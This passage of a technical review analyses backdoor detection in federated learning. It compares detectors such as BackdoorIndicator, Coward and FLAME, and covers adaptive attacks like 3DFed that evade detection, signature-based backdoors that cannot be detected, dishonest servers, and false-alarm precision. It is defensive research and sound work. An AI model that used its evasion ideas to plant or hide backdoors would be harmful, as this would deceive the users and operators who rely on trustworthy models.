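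Passive detectors have faced more determined adaptive attackers. The 3DFed attack checks whether the server accepted its earlier updates and adjusts the next ones accordingly. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran it in *MARS* with four malicious clients among 20. The malicious updates could be shorter than honest ones. Their cosine similarity was about −0.08, both to honest updates and to each other. Honest updates differed more than this in one pair (−0.54) and were much more alike in another (0.77), so the malicious ones looked neither unusually different from the rest nor suspiciously alike. An attacker who knows what Multi-Krum, FLAME or FoolsGold measures can therefore avoid standing out on any of those measures.

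Wan and colleagues argue that such statistics are only loosely connected to backdoors. Ideally, the server would measure how much the trigger changes each neuron's output, but it has neither the trigger nor clean images. They therefore use an upper bound on that change, based on the neuron's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The server can calculate this constant from the model's parameters. Their detector keeps the highest 5% of these values in each layer and clusters the clients by how the values are distributed. But an attacker can calculate the same values for its own model and could try to keep them low during training.

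### What secrecy protects

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only a secret key. In BackdoorIndicator, that key is the planting set with its labels. Li and Dai argue that keeping it secret protects the method from AutoAdapt, an attack that automatically adjusts a malicious model until it passes the defence's checks. Without the planting images, the attacker can't calculate the model's accuracy on them, so it doesn't know whether the model would pass.

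This protection is limited. Li and Dai's own adaptive attacker didn't have the planting set either, but still got almost half of its updates accepted. An attacker can weaken a task it can't see, although secrecy prevents it from checking the result in advance.

In Coward, the server keeps the planting set, trigger and label secret. The label is easy to guess because it has only ten possible values on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100, and it stays the same throughout training. There are far more possible triggers. Li and colleagues tried six watermark triggers, including visible shapes, noise and warping, and reported a TPR of at least 96.5% for each. A server could therefore choose its own trigger without losing much accuracy.

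However, the server sends every client all the parameters of the altered model, which reflect what it learned from the planting images, even though the images themselves stay on the server. Researchers have developed tools to help defenders search a suspect model for hidden triggers, such as Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct one for each class. A malicious client could in principle use such a tool to look for the server's watermark. Coward's default trigger warps each image differently, which may make it harder to reconstruct than a fixed patch. Neither team tested this.

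A client that takes part again can also examine the new global model for signs that the server accepted its last update, as 3DFed does. Each time, the client can learn a little more about which updates the server accepts, even if the images, trigger and threshold remain secret.

### Two results on undetectable backdoors

Two theoretical papers suggest that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical detector. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, compare a network $f$ built from ReLU units with a clean reference function $g$. A backdoor exists if

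$$f(x) \neq g(x) \quad \text{for some } x \in [0,1]^n$$

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor is provably NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. It turns the formula into a network that differs from the reference network only on inputs that correspond to such a combination, so the network has a backdoor only if the formula can be satisfied.

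Wang and colleagues also show that a backdoor can occupy so little of the input space that a search based on sampled inputs and gradients will almost certainly miss it. For example, if a backdoor activates only when each of 100 input values falls in a particular half of its range, a random input has a $2^{-100}$ chance of activating it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. The paper describes two kinds of construction for such a backdoor.

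- In the first, the model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes its answer if so. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. A customer who can only query the model can't distinguish it from a clean one, provided that nobody can forge signatures.
- In the second, the customer can inspect every parameter and still can't find the backdoor. The company hides it in the random numbers with which training begins. The proof covers certain simple networks with random features, not deep networks such as ResNet-18, and assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve.

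Neither paper settles whether a server can detect backdoors in federated learning. NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every possible network (unless all those other problems also have fast solutions). A detector could still work on most of the models that attackers actually return, which is all that a TPR of 95% means. In federated learning, the server also has more information than the customer in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper. It chooses the network's structure and initial random numbers, so a client can't hide anything in them. It also has the model that each client started from, so it can compute exactly what the client changed. It has to decide whether that change is suspicious, rather than whether a finished model has a backdoor.

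These advantages don't guarantee detection. The server doesn't have the client's data, so it can't calculate what an honest update would have been. BackdoorIndicator and Coward test a model by its outputs on the server's own images. If a client trained honestly and then added a backdoor that responds only to signed inputs, its model would give the same outputs on those images as an honest client's model and pass both tests. To be useful to the attacker, the backdoor would have to fit into the existing network and survive averaging with other clients' models. Goldwasser and colleagues don't address averaging, so this attack remains a theoretical possibility.

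### Secure aggregation hides what detectors need

All the detectors discussed so far that assess individual clients need access to each client's update. But updates can reveal information about a client's data, so some systems use secure aggregation. In its usual form, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

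| Client | Update | Added or subtracted | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +3.70 + 1.20 | +5.00 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −3.70 + 5.50 | +1.75 |
| 3 | +0.04 | −1.20 − 5.50 | −6.66 |
| Sum | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.09 |

The server gets the correct sum but learns nothing useful about any one client. (Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that even the size of a masked value reveals nothing, and they can recover if a client drops out.)

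Neither passive nor proactive detection works if the server can't see individual clients' updates or models. Multi-Krum measures the distances between clients' updates, and BackdoorIndicator tests the model each client submits.

The server could still test the aggregate, but a failed test wouldn't identify the client responsible, so the server would have to discard the whole round. Even a few malicious clients could force it to discard a large share of its rounds. A single attacker's effect on the planted task might also be too diluted to detect.

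A variant of FLAME filters the updates while keeping them private. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. The servers then compare, cluster and clip the updates using secure two-party computation, which calculates a joint result without revealing the inputs. Neither server sees an individual update, as long as both follow the protocol and don't collude.

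A planted-task test could use the same arrangement but would need much more computation. FLAME computes 45 pairwise products to compare ten clients' updates, which takes about 500 million multiplications for a ResNet-18 with roughly 11 million parameters. Running one small image through a common version of that network takes about the same number. BackdoorIndicator runs 800 images through each of ten models, so it needs about 8,000 times as many multiplications as FLAME's comparison. Coward uses 200 watermarked images per model and needs about 2,000 times as many. The servers would also have to evaluate the network's ReLU units, whose comparisons are slow under encryption, and reveal only whether each client passed.

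Testing the models inside a secure enclave, an isolated area of the processor like the one CrowdGuard uses, might use fewer resources. The clients would then have to trust the hardware and the program running on it.

### Trusting a server that alters the model

Proactive detection also requires clients to trust the server more, because they receive a model that the server has deliberately changed and can't easily tell whether the change is a harmless test or something else. Goldwasser and colleagues' results apply more directly to a malicious server than to a malicious client, because the server chooses the initial random numbers. For the simple networks in their proof, such a server could hide a backdoor that no client could find.

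Coward's watermark is itself a backdoor, and even if the server is honest, the finished model may still contain it unless the server removes it after the last round. Li and colleagues write that the watermark can partly carry over to images from the main task. If so, anyone who learns the trigger might be able to make the finished model misclassify ordinary photographs as ships. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

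A dishonest server can also harm clients without planting a backdoor. *Poison to Detect*, by El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, studies a server that sends most clients the proper aggregate but sends a chosen client an aggregate made only from that client's own updates. Without the corrections from other clients' updates, the chosen client's model memorises its training data. The server can then more easily tell whether a particular record was in that data.

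They measured this risk with the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | Honest server | Dishonest server |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.511 | 0.701 |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 0.504 | 0.655 |
| PathMNIST pathology images | 0.751 | 0.969 |

El Mestari and colleagues propose three tests that a client can run without contacting other clients. In one, the client gives wrong labels to some examples from its rarest class and trains on them. It then compares the accuracy of its own model and the next global model on those wrong labels:

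$$\text{PES} = \text{Acc}(\text{local}) - \text{Acc}(\text{global})$$

The first test's score is the percentage of wrong labels that the client's own model reproduces minus the percentage that the global model reproduces. If the client's model reproduces 90% and the global model only 15%, the score is 75 percentage points, which suggests that other clients' updates have corrected the error. If the global model reproduces 88%, the score is only 2 points, and the server has probably returned little more than the client's own model. In the second test, the client plants a small backdoor and checks whether it survives averaging. The third uses fingerprints in the gradients or weights. When the server targeted a single client, all three tests detected the attack within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7. F1 combines precision and the share of attacks caught, so a score of 0.7 could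 mean that 30% of alarms are false and the test misses 30% of attacks.

These tests could conflict with proactive detection. BackdoorIndicator and Coward are designed to detect planted backdoors, so a server using either method might reject an update from a client that plants one to check the server. El Mestari and colleagues use the rarest class in the label test partly to avoid setting off the server's defences, but they don't report a test against either method.

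The conflict with RECESS could be worse. RECESS sends each client an altered copy of its own last gradient as the aggregate, which to the client would look much like the attack that El Mestari and colleagues want to expose. BackdoorIndicator and Coward send every client the same altered model, so they shouldn't cause this false alarm. For the same reason, tests that look for a client's own influence in the aggregate would not reveal a server that planted a harmful backdoor in everyone's model.

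Secure aggregation would largely prevent the attack on a single client, because the server would never have that client's update to send back. It would also prevent the server from checking whether that client was malicious.

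## What do false alarms cost, and can published figures be compared?

Even with a detector's TPR and FPR in hand, a server can't tell how likely it is that a flagged client is malicious. That likelihood, called precision, also depends on how many of the tested clients are malicious. If a share $\pi$ of the updates is malicious,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

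On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, Li and colleagues measured a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 9.6% for Coward, apparently with one attacker among the ten clients in every round. Coward therefore averaged 0.99 correct alarms and 9 × 0.096 = 0.86 false alarms per round, so about 53% of the clients it flagged were malicious.

If the server drew clients at random and only one of the 100 was malicious, that client would take part in one round in ten. An average round would then have 0.1 malicious clients and 9.9 honest ones. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the detector would raise 0.099 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones per round, so only about 9% of flagged clients would be malicious.

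| Detector | TPR | FPR | Precision, attacker in every round | Precision, attacker drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coward | 99.0% | 9.6% | 53% | 9% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 93.0% | 31.0% | 25% | 3% |

Under random drawing, even a detector that caught every attacker would need a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Coward's lowest FPR at its default threshold was 1.5%, on EMNIST.

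The harm from low precision depends on what the server does with a flagged client. Discarding one update wastes one client's work for one round. Expelling the client, as FLDetector does, also loses all its later updates. Over 200 rounds, a client takes part about 20 times. If each appearance carried an independent 9.6% risk of a false alarm, 87% of honest clients would be flagged at least once, and a server that expelled clients at the first alarm would lose them.

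With a single attacker, nine rounds in ten have no attacker, and a detector's FPR may differ in those rounds. In a 200-round test against the distributed attack DBA, Subramanian and colleagues' passive detector FedMAST had an overall FPR of 4.2%. Yet it made no mistakes in 98.9% of the rounds with active attackers, so most of its false alarms must have come in rounds without them. The two percentages are consistent with 175 attacked rounds and 25 attack-free ones. In that case, FedMAST would have rejected between 17% and 21% of honest updates in the attack-free rounds.

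The attack-free rounds probably came early in training, which may explain some of the difference. FedMAST also measures each client against the spread of the others. When four of ten updates are malicious, they widen that spread and make the honest ones look less unusual. BackdoorIndicator and Coward test each client separately, so their false-alarm rates should depend less on which other clients are in the round.

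### Repeated rejection of the same clients

An FPR of 9.6% could mean that the server rejects each honest client about twice in 20 appearances, or that it always rejects the same nine or ten of the 99 honest clients and never rejects the rest.

If false alarms were spread evenly across honest clients, the server could find the attacker by waiting. After 20 appearances, the attacker would have about 20 alarms, while any given honest client would have only about a one-in-200,000 chance of ten or more. If instead the same honest clients triggered alarms every time, the attacker would be one of ten or eleven clients that always did so, and further rounds would not help identify it.

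FedMAST's results lie between these extremes. Across the main tests, which used α = 0.9, five of the 100 clients supplied 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for 33.2% of the false rejections. The server rejected 69.2% of their updates, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. These figures imply that it rejected about 9.6% of updates from the remaining honest clients. If the server expelled every client whose updates it rejected at least half the time, it would probably expel most of these five along with the attackers.

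The proactive methods probably also reject the same clients repeatedly. Coward tends to reject honest clients with severely skewed data, and BackdoorIndicator tends to reject honest clients whose models favour a few classes on unfamiliar images. A client's data stay the same from round to round, so whatever caused one false alarm will often cause another. But a server can't necessarily use class mix to predict which clients will be rejected, since the five that FedMAST rejected most often at α = 0.3 had a fairly ordinary mix.

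### What average accuracy can hide

Discarding honest updates should make the global model worse, but published accuracy figures rarely show a drop. When the planting images were random noise and the main task was CIFAR-100, BackdoorIndicator rejected 60.0% of honest updates and Coward rejected 4.4%, yet main-task accuracy was 67.9% with BackdoorIndicator and 67.8% with Coward. On EMNIST, BackdoorIndicator rejected 73.5% and Coward 4.8%, and accuracy was 99.6% with both.

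One reason may be that the attack began at round 1,000 of 1,200, when the model had already learned most of what it would learn. Honest clients are also partly interchangeable in such experiments, because 100 clients share the images of one dataset. If the server rejects an update from a client that has photographs of frogs, the model can still learn to recognise frogs from other clients' updates.

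The average can also hide a large loss in a small part of the task. CIFAR-100's test set has the same number of images in each of its 100 classes, so if the model's accuracy on one class fell from 70% to zero, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. A reader could easily mistake that for ordinary variation between runs.

The loss would be most serious for a class that few other clients hold. Suppose one hospital treats most patients with a rare disease. Its updates will probably look unusual, and if the server kept rejecting them, the model would lose its main source of examples of that disease. Fung and colleagues demonstrated FoolsGold in an extreme case, where each honest client held images of a single digit. If the server had excluded the client with the 1s, the model would not have learned to recognise that digit.

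This risk is still an inference from how the detectors work, because Li and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole test set. A direct test would compare accuracy with and without the detector, both on each class and on the data of the clients it rejects most often. Experimenters could do this easily because they hold all the data, but a deployed server can't measure even the average accuracy.

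### One detector with two false positive rates

Li and Dai report that BackdoorIndicator wrongly rejected 15.8% of honest updates on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues tested it with the same dataset, type of network and kind of attack, and found that it wrongly rejected about three times as many.

| Setting | Li and Dai | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 43.6% to 47.8% |
| α | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 |
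| Planting set | 800 CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 EMNIST characters |
| Attacker's learning rate | 0.01 to 0.05 across their CIFAR-100 tests | 0.03 |
| Start of attack | Round 1,200 | Round 1,000 |
| Threshold | 85% | Apparently the same |

None of these differences seems large enough to explain the gap.

- The planting set is not the cause, because the FPR was still 44.6% when Li and colleagues planted CIFAR-10 photographs.
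- Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced the FPR by only 3.4 percentage points, so a further step to 0.2 would be unlikely to reduce it to 15.8%.
- Halving the attacker's learning rate and using a fainter trigger gave an FPR of 45.3%.
- In Li and Dai's own tests on CIFAR-10, starting the attack at round 800 instead of 1,200 raised the average FPR by about two points.
- The larger planting set should have reduced false alarms. With ten images per label instead of eight, a model has to get nine of ten right to reach 85%, instead of seven of eight. A model that gets each image right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of the former on a given label and a 26% chance of the latter. A threshold of 95% would have reduced false alarms further.

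The honest clients' learning rate may matter more. Li and colleagues used 0.03, while Li and Dai used 0.05, at least on CIFAR-10. A lower rate erases less of the planted task, so more honest clients should fail the test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two papers roughly agree on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the planting set, Li and colleagues found an FPR of 14.2%, apparently at α = 0.9, and Li and Dai found between 6.6% and 19.4% at that α.

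The discrepancy affects how large Coward's improvement appears. Its FPR on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.3 was 8.6%, which is 80% lower than BackdoorIndicator's in the same tests but only 46% lower than the figure in BackdoorIndicator's own paper. The comparison within one paper is fairer in principle because both methods are tested on the same clients, but it depends on one method's designers having configured the other method well.

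### What a common benchmark finds

*BackFed* tries to solve this problem by running many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its survey shows that earlier experiments used different setups. Some average the clients' updates equally, while others weight them by dataset size. Malicious clients may take part once, every few rounds or continuously, and they may all share one dataset or each have their own.

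Such choices can reverse a result. In the experiments that introduced DBA, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, and splitting a trigger between them made the attack stronger. When *BackFed* drew clients at random, DBA succeeded 37.8% of the time on undefended CIFAR-10 models, compared with 58.2% for an undivided trigger.

The benchmark makes one client in ten malicious and draws clients at random, so the number of attackers varies from round to round. The attack begins after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. CIFAR-10 is divided among 100 clients with α = 0.5, while FEMNIST keeps its natural division by writer into 3,550 clients, 30 of which take part in each round. Precision and recall (the TPR) are calculated over rounds with attackers, and the FPR over rounds without them.

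The table gives the results, in per cent, for a fixed trigger. The last column, for attack-free rounds, does not depend on the trigger.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 precision / recall | CIFAR-10 attack success | FEMNIST precision / recall | FPR without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 / 83.0 | 12.2 | 26.3 / 26.3 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 4.1 / 11.5 | 84.2 | 13.5 / 69.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 / 10.4 | 68.2 | 58.1 / 93.7 | 25.6 |
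| RFLBAT | 26.3 / 36.2 | 39.0 | 18.1 / 23.5 | 7.7 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 / 20.0 | 51.9 | 10.6 / 21.4 | 5 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 / 66.6 | 81.6 | 29.5 / 42.7 | 99.1 |

The experimenters tell Multi-Krum how many attackers are in each round, which no real server would know. It rejects exactly that many updates, so its precision equals its recall and it raises no false alarms when nobody attacks. Multi-Krum is the best detector on CIFAR-10 but, even with this advantage, is among the worst on FEMNIST, while the reverse is true of DeepSight. A ranking from one dataset therefore doesn't hold on the other, even under a common set of rules.

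BackdoorIndicator, the only proactive detector in the benchmark, seems to have flagged almost every client on CIFAR-10. Rounds with at least one attacker average 1.5 malicious clients out of ten, so flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. Across five attacks, BackdoorIndicator's precision was between 10.7% and 13.7%, and its recall was between 66.6% and 100%. Its reported FPR of 99.1% is consistent with this. That figure appears among the FEMNIST results but probably comes from CIFAR-10, because BackdoorIndicator's precision and recall on FEMNIST imply that it flagged only about one honest client in eight when attackers were present.

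This is so much worse than in either of the other papers that the set-up may be the cause. For defences that use a server learning rate, *BackFed* sets it to 0.1, so each round moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards the clients' average. If this applied to BackdoorIndicator, the server would plant its task at full strength every round, but honest training would remove only a tenth as much of it from the global model as it would at a rate of 1. The task could then build up until no client could erase it in one round. Rerunning the test with a rate of 1 would check this guess.

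The result does show that excessive false alarms can help an attacker and reduce accuracy. The fixed-trigger attack succeeded 81.6% of the time with this detector, compared with 58.2% without a defence, because the server rejected almost all honest updates and accepted a third of the malicious ones. In a run without attackers, main-task accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 70.7% to 74.1% for the other five detectors. FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates in the same test and still reached 72.6%, so the damage was visible in average accuracy only in the most extreme case.

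The benchmark provides limited evidence on how differing client data affects defences. One of its stated aims is to test robustness at several levels of heterogeneity, but it reports defence results only for α = 0.5 and FEMNIST's natural split. Those two settings also differ in their images, networks and numbers of clients, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of uneven data.

The main tests of BackdoorIndicator and Coward leave out attacks like IBA, which trains a small network to generate triggers that exploit the global model's existing weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, yet the attack succeeded every time. Rejecting updates can't remove a weakness that honest training also leaves in the model.

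### Small images and simulated clients

Almost all the evidence on detection comes from classifying very small images. CIFAR images are 32 pixels square and EMNIST characters are 28. The clients are simulated. Li and Dai, for example, ran all 100 of theirs on one machine with a single graphics card. Subramanian and colleagues used a residual network with about 0.27 million parameters, roughly one-fortieth as many as an ordinary ResNet-18. *BackFed* notes that it has no medical or time-series data, although hospitals and banks are among the main intended users of federated learning.

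There is especially little evidence on how proactive detectors perform on networks without batch normalisation. The closest thing to a test is the benchmark's FEMNIST experiment, which uses LeNet, a small network that has no batch normalisation in its usual form. BackdoorIndicator detected between 24.0% and 42.7% of malicious updates there, depending on the attack, compared with 99.0% in Li and Dai's test on EMNIST with ResNet-18. The gap may not be due to the network, because the number of clients, the division of the data and the timing of the attack also differed. Li and Dai's good result for VGG16 doesn't show whether the detector works without batch normalisation, because that network is commonly used both with and without it.

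Transformers, the networks behind current language models, generally use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance afresh for each input and keeps no running record. This could help or hurt a planted-task test. A client's training can't spoil the test by shifting a running record, but the server also can't protect the main task by restoring the old running values before the broadcast. The server might therefore have to plant the task more gently, and the task may then not last long enough to be useful.

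There appear to be no published tests of BackdoorIndicator or Coward on a language model. Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph, a passive method, on Llama 2. *BackFed* includes two language tasks, predicting the next word in Reddit comments and classifying tweets as positive or negative, but uses them only to test attacks. With no defence, backdoors in both tasks worked more than 95% of the time, and still did 200 rounds after the attack ended.

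Next-word prediction would also be difficult for both proactive methods. The Reddit model predicts one of 50,000 words, any of which could be the attacker's target. BackdoorIndicator needs several planted examples for each possible target, so at eight per word, as on CIFAR-100, the server would need 400,000 examples. Coward needs only one watermark word, and an attacker would be unlikely to choose the same one. But an honest model that had forgotten the watermark would almost never produce that word by chance, so it would fail the 5% threshold that such a model can pass on CIFAR-10. Coward's false alarms would therefore depend entirely on how well the watermark survived honest training on text.
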